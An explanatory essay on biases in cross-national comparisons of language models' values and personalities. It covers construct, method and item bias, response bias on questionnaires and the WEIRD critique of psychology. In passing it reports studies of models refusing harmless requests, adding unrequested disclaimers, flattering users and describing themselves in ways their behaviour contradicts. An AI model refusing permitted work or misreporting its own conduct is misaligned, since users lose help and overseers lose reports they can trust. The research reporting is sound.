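# Comparing the Values of AI Models from Different Countries Without Cultural Measurement Bias

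## When is a comparison of models from different countries biased?

Researchers, companies and governments compare large language models built by companies in the United States, China, France and several other countries on their moral views, political answers and handling of dangerous requests. They mostly do this by asking each model the same questions and comparing the scores. Cross-cultural psychologists have long compared people from different countries in this way. They call a comparison biased when scores differ for some reason other than the property being tested, and their categories of such reasons apply fairly well to language models.

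In July 2026 the blogger pakesmichael, in *The Missing Sentence*, gave several models a dilemma in Chinese about obeying parents. A 28-year-old has a promising job in Shenzhen and likes the life there, but ageing parents keep urging a return to the home town, where they have found a stable post. The blogger asked each model five times and counted the answers that contained some version of "it's your decision". Such a sentence appeared in four of the five answers from GPT-5.5, made by the American company OpenAI, and in none of the five from Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot.

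It is tempting to conclude that the American model prizes independence and the Chinese one duty to parents. Several other explanations need no difference in values at all:

- Chance. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, and five runs are few. If someone shuffled these ten answers at random between the two models, all four "your decision" answers would still land on one side about once in 21 tries.
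- The choice of models. DeepSeek, also Chinese, had the sentence in five answers out of five. With DeepSeek in Kimi's place, the contrast disappears.
- Settings. Kimi K3 ran at its maximum reasoning effort, which the user could not lower, so the models did not work under equal conditions.
- The thing counted. All the models gave the same practical advice: agree on two or three years with concrete targets, visit more, buy the parents health insurance. They differed in a form of words.
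- Scoring. The blogger does not read Chinese, and checked the answers through machine translation and keyword searches after an American model, Claude, had scored them.
- The question itself. Another item about parents might have come out the other way round.

That last possibility is real. In *C-VARC*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) built dilemmas from conflicting Chinese rules of conduct, including one that set a child's wishes against parental authority. The Chinese models DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao sided with the child, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the American company Anthropic, sided with the parents. We can't infer much about China or America from either result, and the blogger rightly dropped the East-against-West interpretation after seeing DeepSeek's answers.

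### How a model comes to give an answer

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts its internal numbers to make the true continuation more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no settled way of answering questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it on sample conversations, have people or another AI model rate its answers, and adjust it again to make highly rated answers more likely. Companies give the raters rules for what a good answer looks like, and often add instructions and filters around the finished product.

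When a user asks something, the model computes a number $z_i$ for every possible next token $i$, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. At a temperature ($T$) near zero, it almost always picks the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely ones more often. Suppose a model, asked to rate a statement from 1 to 5, puts 60% on "4" and 40% on "3". A single run will show only one of those answers. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which compared ten Chinese and ten American models, therefore gave each questionnaire to each model twenty times under every condition and averaged the answers. Setting the temperature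 to zero makes answers more repeatable, but it hides how close the second most probable answer was.

Model origin, meaning the country where the developer is based, can affect a model's answers in several ways. Developers everywhere need as much training text as they can get, and about half of the internet is in English, by an estimate that Haslett and colleagues cite. Some developers also train on the output of other companies' models. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek did this with GPT models, and if so, a Chinese model could have picked up American habits from the data. Models also learn from raters what counts as a helpful or harmful answer. The Chinese government legally requires models made in China to embed socialist values. In every country, company policy decides which topics a model refuses.

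Outsiders can rarely tell these routes apart, because developers keep their training data secret. *Value systems of artificial intelligence and university students* found differences between ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on a values test, but warns against reading them as cultural, since design, optimisation and filtering could also produce them. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025) calls for new methods to separate bias from a developer's guardrails from bias in its data.

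Late training can also change a model's score a lot without changing its country of origin. Wu and colleagues trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from the American company Meta, on 5,000 questions and answers that a DeepSeek model had written. All the copies would still usually be labelled American. Those trained on questions based on concrete Chinese rules of conduct averaged about 66% on CMoralEval, a Chinese test of moral judgement, while those trained on questions based on bare value names such as "integrity" averaged 53%.

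### What the comparisons count as values

Researchers measure "value alignment" by how far a model's output agrees with a standard they have chosen, which may be a population's survey answers, a book of rules or a scoring guide. The output comes from four kinds of task.

Many studies collect stated values. Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek a 40-item questionnaire that psychologists use to find out which values people put first. Haslett and colleagues used two questionnaires and compared each model's ratings with those of individual Chinese and American respondents. They first rescaled every set of ratings to an average of zero, so that a habit of rating everything high would drop out, and then computed the cosine similarity of the two lists $x$ and $y$:

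$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

With ratings centred this way, the figure equals an ordinary correlation. It is high when the model and the person rate the same items highest and lowest, however high or low their ratings are overall.

Other researchers study how models resolve moral conflicts. *Cross-cultural value alignment frameworks for responsible AI governance* (2025) used dilemmas between two defensible options, such as truth and loyalty. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) used requests for advice, including one from an eldest child who has a career offer abroad and parents who need support at home.

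Political answers concern governments, leaders and contested policies. When asked about China's three-child policy, DeepSeek called it "a scientific decision made in the interests of the nation and the people", which *DeepSeek for healthcare* classifies as propaganda. Safety behaviour is what a model does when an answer could hurt someone. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) wrote 500 questions like those children aged 7 to 11 ask. They had an LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' answers, rate the replies from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, including content safety, emotional support and boundary-setting.

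Questionnaires and dilemmas should not be expected to give the same result. On the questionnaires, all twenty models that Haslett and colleagues tested answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the dilemmas, both Chinese and Western models put community above the individual, which the study describes as a collectivist orientation. Someone could use the first result to report that the world's models are American, or the second to report that they are collectivist, so each claim should name the task it is based on.

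### Construct, method and item bias

The standard classification of bias comes from the Dutch psychologist Fons van de Vijver and several co-authors. *Methods and Data Analysis for Cross-Cultural Research* (van de Vijver and Leung, 1997) set it out, and *Bias and equivalence in cross-cultural assessment* (van de Vijver and Tanzer, 1997) gave it the form that most later work follows. On this account, bias occurs when differences in scores do not correspond to differences in the underlying trait. A later encyclopedia article, *Cross-Cultural Research Methods in Psychology* (van de Vijver, 2015), defines bias more briefly as "the generic term for multiple explanations of cross-cultural differences".

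Bias is a systematic error. *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Research* (He and van de Vijver, 2012) stresses that bias should recur if someone repeats the study, unlike random error. Asking Kimi K3 the same question five hundred times instead of five would reduce the random error but not the bias.

**Construct bias** arises when the property being measured (the construct) has a different meaning or involves different behaviour in the groups compared. Van de Vijver and Tanzer's example is filial piety, the conduct of a good son or daughter. Chinese children have more obligations to their parents than Western children, and different ones, such as a readiness to support them financially in old age. A Western questionnaire leaves out some of these obligations, while a Chinese one includes behaviour that Western respondents hardly connect with filial piety. Van de Vijver and Tanzer suggest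 comparing only the part of the construct that both groups share and acknowledging that it covers one group incompletely.

The Shenzhen answers have the same problem. In four of its five runs, DeepSeek said that true filial piety means living one's own life well and becoming strong enough to support one's parents. A scorer who equates filial piety with obedience would rate those answers low on it, although they would rate high under DeepSeek's definition. The problem is easier to see in the child-safety test of Arif and colleagues, which scored cultural alignment for China, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The judge applied the same core child-safety rules throughout and added a separate set of cultural rules for each country. Every model scored highest for Nigeria. The models may serve Nigerian children best, or the Nigerian rules may be easier to satisfy. Because the cultural rules differed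 by country, the scores do not show which explanation is right.

**Method bias** comes from how a study is done, and it has three varieties.

*Sample bias* means that the groups differ in something besides the construct. If two countries' samples differ in schooling, a gap in mental test scores may reflect that difference. For models, the sample is the few products chosen to represent a country. DeepSeek was the only Chinese model in Segerer's study, and the Shenzhen dilemma shows how much a result can depend on that choice. Models can also differ in knowledge. *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (2026) found that American models did worse than Chinese ones on questions about traditional Chinese culture, so a model may appear to reject a point of Chinese etiquette that it simply doesn't know. The human respondents used for comparison are a sample too. Haslett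 and colleagues object to an earlier comparison of Chinese and American models because it used 30 Chinese university students, its only human respondents, to represent Western opinion.

*Instrument bias* comes from the test's format. Van de Vijver and Tanzer cite a study in which Hispanic respondents chose the ends of a five-point scale more often than white Americans did, but the difference disappeared on a ten-point scale. Language models can show far stronger response bias, the tendency to agree or to favour some option whatever the question says. A careful questionnaire mixes forward-keyed items, where agreement signals more of the trait, with reverse-keyed items, where it signals less. People who agree with the first kind tend to disagree with the second, and the correlation between the two sets is between −.69 and −.82. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports figures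 from earlier work in which the correlation for language models is between +.61 and +.81, because models tend to agree with both kinds. By the same figures, response bias explains 81–90% of the variation in models' answers and 9–16% in people's.

A model's tendency to agree can change how much it seems to value obedience, depending on the question format. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, reprinted in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024), asks for a rating from 1 to 5 of the statement "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue". A model that agrees with every statement will seem to value obedience. The World Values Survey, an international poll, covers a similar topic with a card listing eleven qualities that children might learn at home, which *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) gave to models in full. Obedience is last on the card, and respondents may choose at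 most five qualities, so choosing obedience means leaving out something like independence or good manners. Two models could easily rank in one order on the first format and the opposite order on the second. If both had exactly the same tendency to agree, a comparison between them might still be valid, but a comparison of either with people would not be.

*Administration bias* comes from the circumstances in which questions are asked. He and van de Vijver mention a study of political knowledge in which African American respondents got fewer answers right when the interviewer was a European American. For a model, the circumstances include the language of the prompt, the instructions that precede it and the reasoning setting. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) gave the same models a moral questionnaire in six languages and obtained different profiles. In Hindi, for example, sanctity rose relative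 to the other values. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) put statements to two Chinese and two American models, each in its "native" language. The American models described unpaid internships as unequal treatment, and the Chinese models described them as a privilege that those in power may grant. The study concluded that models reflect the values of the countries that developed them. That may be true, but the prompt language changed along with the model's origin, so either could have produced the difference.

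The choice of scorer can also bias a comparison. Arif and colleagues tested seven language models as judges, and the one they chose, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave lower scores on average than the other six. If a study scored each country's models with a judge from that country, differences in how strictly the judges score would affect its results.

**Item bias** sits in a single question. Van de Vijver and Tanzer imagine a geography test that asks for the capital of Poland. Pupils in central Europe have an advantage over pupils in Australia who know just as much geography. Formally, an item $X$ is biased when people from groups A and B with the same standing $\theta$ on the construct do not have the same expected score on it:

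$$E(X \mid \theta, A) \neq E(X \mid \theta, B)$$

For a language model, a company rule about one topic may play the same role as distance from Poland. Haslett and colleagues asked their models how justifiable nineteen actions are. Five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Ernie 4.5 from the Chinese company Baidu, refused to rate some items, such as abortion, in all twenty runs, so the main analysis of that survey left them out. More models answered when the prompt told them to be a Chinese or an American national, which suggests that the refusals had little to do with any stable view of abortion. Refusals are visible in the data, but if a developer had trained a model to give a cautious middle rating on the same item, that rating would go unnoticed and be counted as an opinion.

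### A test can be sound and still not compare

Any statement that a test is biased has to name the groups being compared. Van de Vijver and Tanzer note that an instrument that shows bias between Germans and Japanese may show none between Germans and Danes, so a general list of biased tests to avoid would not work. In an analogy from He and van de Vijver, kilometres and miles are both good units for road distances, but it is a mistake to compare 100 kilometres with 100 miles as if the units were the same.

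The same data can be fair for one purpose and biased for another. In the child-safety test, country-specific rules bias a comparison of Nigeria with Pakistan, but two models scored for Pakistan face the same rules, so their scores are reasonably comparable in that respect. Asking each model questions in its home language confounds a study of how a model's origin affects its answers, but it suits a study of what typical users in Beijing and Chicago would read.

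He and van de Vijver write that a test's local validity and its comparability across cultures "can be incompatible goals". They distinguish three ways to obtain a test for a new culture: translate an existing one closely, adapt the items that don't suit the new culture, or assemble a new test from local material. A newly assembled test fits the culture best, but its scores can't be compared numerically with scores from elsewhere. Close translation allows numerical comparison, but the comparison is valid only if the original concepts apply in the new culture, and those concepts mostly come from research on Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) populations.

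Wu and colleagues based their rule collection on China's core socialist values. When five Chinese annotators who had not helped to build it chose among possible responses, they picked the one that followed its rules between 87.5% and 98.2% of the time. That is decent evidence that the collection is valid within its declared framework. An American model's low score on it would show distance from that framework. Someone could build an equally careful American collection, on which a Chinese model might score low, but the difference between the two scores would have no meaning. Comparing them would require evidence of measurement invariance, meaning that a test relates to its construct in the same way in each group, and there is no direct way to check this when the two tests have different items and standards.

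## Do questionnaires written for people measure anything stable in a language model?

Most studies of a model's stated values use a questionnaire that psychologists wrote for people. Most research on how language models answer such questionnaires uses personality tests, but values questionnaires also ask for ratings on a scale and can go wrong in the same way.

The most common personality tests measure the "Big Five" traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Agreeing with a forward-keyed item, such as "I worry about things" for neuroticism, raises the trait score, while agreeing with a reverse-keyed item, such as "I keep my cool", lowers it. Researchers score the test by flipping the answers to reverse-keyed items, so that a 2 on a five-point scale becomes a 4, and then averaging all the answers for each trait. Many widely used questionnaires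 have few or no reverse-keyed items, a modest flaw with human respondents that can determine the result with language models.

### How a bias passes for a trait

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe respondent $i$'s answer to item $j$ with a simple equation:

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

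Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's level of the trait, and $k_j$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The term $b_i$ is response bias, positive for a lean towards high numbers and negative for a lean towards low ones, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. A strong trait raises answers to forward-keyed items and lowers answers to reverse-keyed ones, whereas response bias moves both in the same direction.

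Suppose two models, A and B, both have a trait level of 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. A leans half a point towards high numbers, and B leans half a point towards low ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Bias | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average answer, forward-keyed items | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Average answer, reverse-keyed items | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Reverse-keyed items after flipping | 3.0 | 4.0 |
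| Score with equal numbers of both | 3.5 | 3.5 |

If all the items are forward-keyed, A scores a full point above B, although the two don't differ in the trait. The gap reverses if all the items are reverse-keyed, and the biases cancel if there are equal numbers of each.

A researcher can also estimate the two quantities separately. If $F$ and $R$ are a respondent's average answers to forward- and reverse-keyed items before any flipping, then

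$$\hat\theta = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(F - R), \qquad \hat b = \tfrac{1}{2}(F + R) - m$$

For model A this gives a trait of 3.5 and a bias of +0.5, as it should.

The same reasoning shows what sets the members of a whole group apart. Noise aside, $F$ equals $\theta + b$ and $R$ equals $2m - \theta + b$. Where respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high $F$ have a low $R$, and the correlation between the two is negative. Where they differ mainly in bias, $F$ and $R$ rise and fall together, and the correlation is positive. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance is simply one variance minus the other:

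$$\mathrm{Cov}(F, R) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$$

Bias then accounts for $(1+\rho)/2$ of the variation that trait and bias produce together, where $\rho$ is the correlation. If the correlation is +.68, for example, bias accounts for 84% of that variation.

### 56 models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models the IPIP-NEO-300, a public-domain Big Five inventory with 300 items, asking each item in a fresh conversation at temperature zero. They compared the models' answers with archived answers from 20,993 people. The test suits this analysis well because between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed.

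The figures that *GYROval* reports come from this study. For every trait, forward and reverse averages correlated negatively among people and positively among models (+.61 to +.81). By the formula above, bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. Five of the models each answered all 300 items with the same number. Without them, the correlations among models fall slightly, to between +.55 and +.74.

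The 84% figure is the share of the differences between models that comes from bias, not the share of any one answer. If developers had trained all 56 models to have nearly the same personality, their traits would vary little, and even a modest bias would account for most of the differences between them. The bias is still a problem for comparing models, because a comparison depends entirely on those differences.

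The study also undermines a common check on test quality, Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when answers to a scale's items rise and fall together across respondents. Meyer and colleagues calculated it for the five personality scales and for 24 further instruments on risk-taking, which 1,507 people had also completed. On instruments with almost no reverse-keyed items, alpha for the models was between .85 and .96, which would normally be considered excellent. On balanced instruments the items no longer rose and fell together, and in one case alpha fell to −.52. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −.95 with the average correlation between items for the models, but at only −.41 for people. So a high alpha from a mostly forward-keyed questionnaire is no evidence that a language model has the trait.

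Some of the risk instruments were tasks, such as choosing between lotteries, and these did no better than the questionnaires. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that favours the letter B will appear to favour risk. The link between keying and apparent reliability held in all ten ways the researchers asked the questions. Negative wording doesn't explain the personality result either, because the correlations barely changed when the researchers left out the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation.

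### What greater capability changes

Of the 56 models, 46 were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and had 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Many are small models that few people would choose as an everyday assistant. The other ten were commercial products from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI.

Among the open-weight models, larger ones had slightly smaller biases, but the correlation was never stronger than −.25 and was not statistically significant for any trait. The commercial models were less biased. Their typical bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about twice as large on openness and extraversion, and fell in between on neuroticism. Across all the instruments with both kinds of item, the study's measure of bias averaged 0.23 for commercial models and 0.48 for open-weight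 ones. The figure for the average person was 0.09, but this somewhat understates individual people's bias, because opposite biases cancel when many people's answers are averaged.

The figure of 81–90% therefore describes a pool of mostly small open-weight models. The bias is probably lower in the flagship products of American and Chinese companies, but ten models are too few to say how much lower. The forward and reverse averages of those ten still correlated positively, but more weakly.

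### More than a habit of agreeing

Some of the models that Meyer and colleagues tested tend to choose answers towards the top of the scale, and others towards the bottom. Acquiescence, the survey researchers' term for a habit of agreeing, does not fully explain this bias, because learning to agree with users in late training should push all the models the same way. The difference in direction makes the models harder to compare, because only a bias they all shared would cancel out.

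Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for acquiescence by asking questions about legal texts in two forms. The first was a neutral choice between two labels, such as "Valid" or "Void", and the second was a yes/no question in which "yes" meant the first label. In English, all five models chose the first label less often in the yes/no form. GPT-4o gave the equivalent of the second label 70% more often. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern, so a response bias measured in one language may not carry over to another.

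Braun concludes that models lean towards the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement. The counts for the "Do you disagree?" wording fit this poorly. A consistent model should say "no" to that wording as often as it chose the first label in the neutral version. GPT-4o chose that label 2,129 times but said "no" only 1,476 times, and the other four models also said "no" less often than expected. A simpler account is that the models became less willing to accept the first label under every English wording. Either way, they did not behave like acquiescent people. Not all models lean towards "no", either. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) asked yes/no questions about logic and found some models strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no".

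The obvious correction is to use equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items. Meyer and colleagues suggest a simpler one, which they have not tested: printing the answer scale backwards for half of the items. Printing it backwards for all of them made no difference. Centring the ratings, as Haslett and colleagues did, also removes a constant bias, but it removes any real difference in overall level too.

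Balancing can't supply information that the answers lack. A model that replies "4" to every item and a model that replies "2" to every item both score exactly 3.0 on a balanced test. If a study publishes only the trait scores, the two models will appear to have the same moderate personality, so it should publish $\hat b$ next to each score. The correction also doesn't remove a preference for the ends or the middle of the scale, because the equation has no term for it.

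Balancing also doesn't remove socially desirable answering. A model trained to sound kind will agree that it values cooperation and disagree that it is selfish, as a kind person would, so the equation includes this effect in the trait. To measure the effect, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave models the same inventory under two instructions, one to answer honestly and one to make a good impression. Making the models choose between statements that sound about equally good reduced the effect, but there was a trade-off with how well the test recovered the intended profile, and this trade-off differed between models.

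### Scores against behaviour

A test could pass every check so far and still be useless if its scores were unrelated to what a model does for its users. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, looked for this relationship in tests of sexism, racism and morality. They gave 17 models an established scale for each and paired it with an everyday task. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted gender-stereotyped words. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users who were otherwise identical. For morality, the models gave advice on dilemmas.

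The scales correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores had higher racism scores ($r_s = .47$), and models that put more weight on fairness scored lower on hostile sexism ($r_s = -.37$). A shared tendency to agree with statements could produce the first correlation, but not the second. Rewording the items changed the models' answers about as much as it changed people's, but reversing the order of the answer options badly disrupted many models' answers.

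The models with the best questionnaire scores on sexism and racism tended to behave worse in the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on the sexism scale, yet filled its letters for women with phrases about their warmth. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt item such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's safety training and a request for a letter does not. A regulator who relied on the questionnaire would have approved some of the wrong models, although the study used only one task per trait, and another measure of sexist writing might have ranked the models differently.

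Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, used a test closer to ordinary use. They took 104 real queries, each with five possible replies that human raters had linked to particular values and traits, and computed how probable each reply was for eight open-weight models. They used these probabilities to rank each model's values, then compared that ranking with the one from questionnaires. Two values questionnaires agreed with each other at .74 on average, but with the reply probabilities at only about .3. For the Big Five personality traits, questionnaires agreed with each other at .77, but with the reply probabilities at only .26 and .11. In people, questionnaire profiles did predict which replies a person would identify with, so the two methods do measure some of the same things.

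The averages hide large differences between models. The questionnaires and the replies agreed well for Qwen 2.5 72B (.64 to .90), but for Gemma 3 27B the personality rankings ran in opposite directions. Song and colleagues think that questionnaire items make it obvious what they measure, which lets a model answer all the items on one trait alike. When they disguised the items, the answers became less consistent. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire items into concrete scenarios and also found that models' self-reports did not predict their choices.

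### Would tests made for AI do better?

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, a position paper first posted in July 2025, that we should not expect these scores to be valid for language models. A heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. Psychologists fit a test's items and scoring to a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and must show measurement invariance before they can use its scores for another population. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to treat a model's score as a measure of the human trait without first showing this.

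Their worked example uses the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Open-mindedness explains about 36% of the variation in answers to this item in a human sample, but only about 6% over 100 runs of GPT-4. This difference is weaker evidence against a stable trait in GPT-4 than it looks, because repeated runs of one model differ mostly by chance. The researchers also had to drop 18 of the test's 60 items because GPT-4 never varied its answers to them. A respondent who always gives the same answer may have a very stable trait, but this kind of analysis can't detect it.

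Sühr and colleagues' warning about averages is more convincing. In one reference sample, people's average scores on the Big Five lay between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale. The model that replies "4" to everything, and so scores 3.0 on a balanced test, would look human by this measure. They do not object to benchmarks that rank models on a task, as long as nobody presents the results as measurements of intelligence or personality. For traits, they want new tests based on how AI systems actually differ.

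Contreras (2026) built a questionnaire for language models in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Its 300 items cover things that assistants do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for, and about half of the direct statements are reverse-keyed. Twenty-five models from 17 developers in the United States, China, France, Canada and Israel answered every item 30 times. Their answers grouped into five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Internal consistency was excellent by the usual standards, with an alpha of .93 or higher for each factor.

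Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user prompts from the same models. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the same five qualities, and three LLM judges rated all 2,500. People and judges agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of .51, but the models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only .09. The mismatch is most telling for guardedness, which human raters judged more consistently than any other quality but which had a correlation of −.14 with self-report. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Self-reports and human ratings showed some agreement only on verbosity, at .40, and with 25 models even that could be chance.

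The gap remained after Contreras replaced the borrowed vocabulary of human personality, so that vocabulary can't be the whole problem. The answer format may be part of it. Contreras also wrote items that describe a scenario and offer four responses, and these ranked the models in an order unrelated to the ranking from agree/disagree items on the same topics.

Contreras found that checking one automated measure against another can be misleading. On responsiveness, self-report correlated at .53 with the LLM judges' ratings but at only .18 with human ratings. Without human raters, researchers would have concluded that the scale was valid.

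### The case for something stable

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They gave 18 models two Big Five inventories and 11 related tests, and found that scores from the larger models with assistant training were reliable and valid by the standards psychologists apply to people. When they told a model to take on a trait to a given degree, the change also showed in the social media posts it wrote.

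To get enough variation, they gave each model 1,250 combinations of instructions and short invented biographies, such as a person who likes to remodel homes, and analysed the differences within that one model. The results show that a capable model can play a character consistently from one questionnaire to the next. Meyer and colleagues asked whether models differ from one another when nobody assigns them a character, so both findings can be true. A comparison of countries depends on Meyer and colleagues' question, because it usually tests each model as its developer ships it.

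Other researchers did find stable differences between models in their normal state. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven psychological scales to three Chinese and six American models, five times each in Chinese and in English. A classifier that saw only the answers could tell which of the nine models had produced them 81–83% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. It was still right up to 78% of the time when trained on one language and tested on the other. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) also reports coherent profiles, more stable for personality than for psychiatric symptoms, but did not check them against behaviour.

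However, repeatable answers can also come from a bias. Meyer and colleagues found that each model's bias was steady in direction and size, at least within one questionnaire, so it could identify a model as well as a trait would. Shao and colleagues could identify a model 67–78% of the time from only the pattern of items it failed to answer. The profiles also didn't consistently group by country. Of the nine models, Kimi K2 gave the answers most favourable to social dominance, while Doubao, also Chinese, gave some of the least favourable.

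*Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) is better evidence of something stable because it separates out rating bias. Models rated words on 14 qualities, including how moral or pleasant they are. The study split the variation in ratings into what all models share, each model's general lean, and each model's reactions to particular words. These reactions accounted for 4.8% to 34.0% of the variation, depending on the quality, and formed a recognisable pattern for each model. So something about a model persists beyond its habits with a rating scale, but whether it affects how the model treats users is still unknown.

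Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, suggest that self-reports might be useful when the questions are about one specific behaviour. They compared Big Five items, such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious", with specific questions, such as how the model intends to play a particular card game, and then had 11 models perform the task. On tests of risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the Big Five items did not predict behaviour, but the specific questions did, with an average correlation of .40, about as well as stated intentions do in people.

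That result came from conversations in which the model could still see its own questionnaire answers. In separate conversations, the correlation fell only from .67 to .53 for honesty, but from .47 to −.07 for sycophancy. The questions had been influencing the behaviour they were supposed to predict. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still showed a clear positive correlation overall. These correlations, too, describe variation within each model under different settings and instructions, not differences between models.

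To reconcile the two camps, a study would have to ask many current models balanced questions about specific behaviours, have people rate those behaviours in separate conversations, and check whether the questionnaire and the ratings rank the models in the same order. Contreras did most of this, but with general self-descriptions, while Kocielnik and colleagues used specific questions but did not test whether they rank models correctly. If the rankings agreed, a short questionnaire could replace much slower tests of behaviour, at least for the behaviours it asks about. Until that is shown, a gap between a Chinese and an American model on a personality or values scale shows only that they answer that scale differently.

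## Whose values does the test take as its standard?

A researcher could remove every response bias from a questionnaire and still compare models unfairly, because the comparison also depends on which values the questionnaire covers and whose answers serve as the standard. Researchers have mostly taken the values from Western psychology and the standard answers from Western respondents, which can build construct bias into the test.

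### Concepts from inside and outside a culture

In 1954 the linguist Kenneth Pike extended a distinction from the study of speech to human behaviour in general. Phonetics describes speech sounds in terms that fit any language, while phonemics describes which sounds speakers of one language treat as different. The "p" in "pin" comes with a puff of air and the "p" in "spin" doesn't. English speakers treat them as one sound, but in Mandarin the puff alone can turn one word into another. Pike shortened the terms to *etic*, for concepts that an outside observer applies to every culture, and *emic*, for concepts that members of a culture use themselves.

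Berry's *Imposed Etics—Emics—Derived Etics* uses the term "imposed etic" for an emic concept that a researcher takes from their own culture and applies to another as if it were etic. This mistake is easy to make because etic research typically starts from Western models and tries them out elsewhere, as Lancaster University's *Emic-etic distinction* notes. In an example from He and van de Vijver, Chinese outpatients with depression complained mainly of physical symptoms, while Australian outpatients more often stressed low mood and anxious thoughts. A questionnaire about mood alone would probably miss many of the Chinese cases. The alternative is a derived etic, a concept that researchers reach by studying each culture on its own terms and keeping what the cultures share.

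Filial piety is the standard example of construct bias, but its history is more complicated than the usual contrast between a broad Chinese concept and a narrow Western one. *Evolution of the Conceptualization of Filial Piety in the Global Context* (Bedford and Yeh, 2021) reports that scholars of China borrowed the term from research on Western societies. The term has Latin roots, and Roman law stressed the father's power and the son's duty to obey but did not mention affection. The first psychologists to measure filial piety in Chinese societies asked mostly about obedience and sacrifice, and Bedford and Yeh suspect that the Western definition influenced them. Those psychologists found that filial piety was declining and that people who endorsed it tended to be passive, uncreative and superstitious.

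Other researchers asked what people themselves meant by filial piety. Interviews with winners of national awards for filial piety showed that they valued love and affection most. In another study, both old and young people held strong filial beliefs but ranked respect first and obedience last. Yeh therefore separated an authoritarian side, in which children submit because their role demands it, from a reciprocal side, in which they care for their parents out of affection and gratitude. People high on the authoritarian side tended to be more neurotic and less open to experience, while people high on the reciprocal side tended to be less neurotic and more open. A questionnaire about obedience alone would be a poor measure of who is filial.

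Bedford and Yeh recommend this two-sided model for every society, which would make it a derived etic. But the model is their own, and their case for using it outside Chinese societies relies largely on reinterpreting studies that others designed for different purposes.

DeepSeek's answers to the Shenzhen dilemma mostly fit what Yeh calls reciprocal filial piety, while the Moral Foundations Questionnaire's item on obedience to parents covers only the authoritarian kind.

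### The WEIRD critique

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The Weirdest People in the World?*, argued that behavioural scientists had been generalising about humanity from a small and unusual part of it. They cited an analysis of studies published in the top journals of six branches of psychology between 2003 and 2007. Of the participants, 96% came from Western industrialised countries, which have 12% of the world's population, and 68% came from the United States alone. In the leading journal of social psychology, two thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of psychology students.

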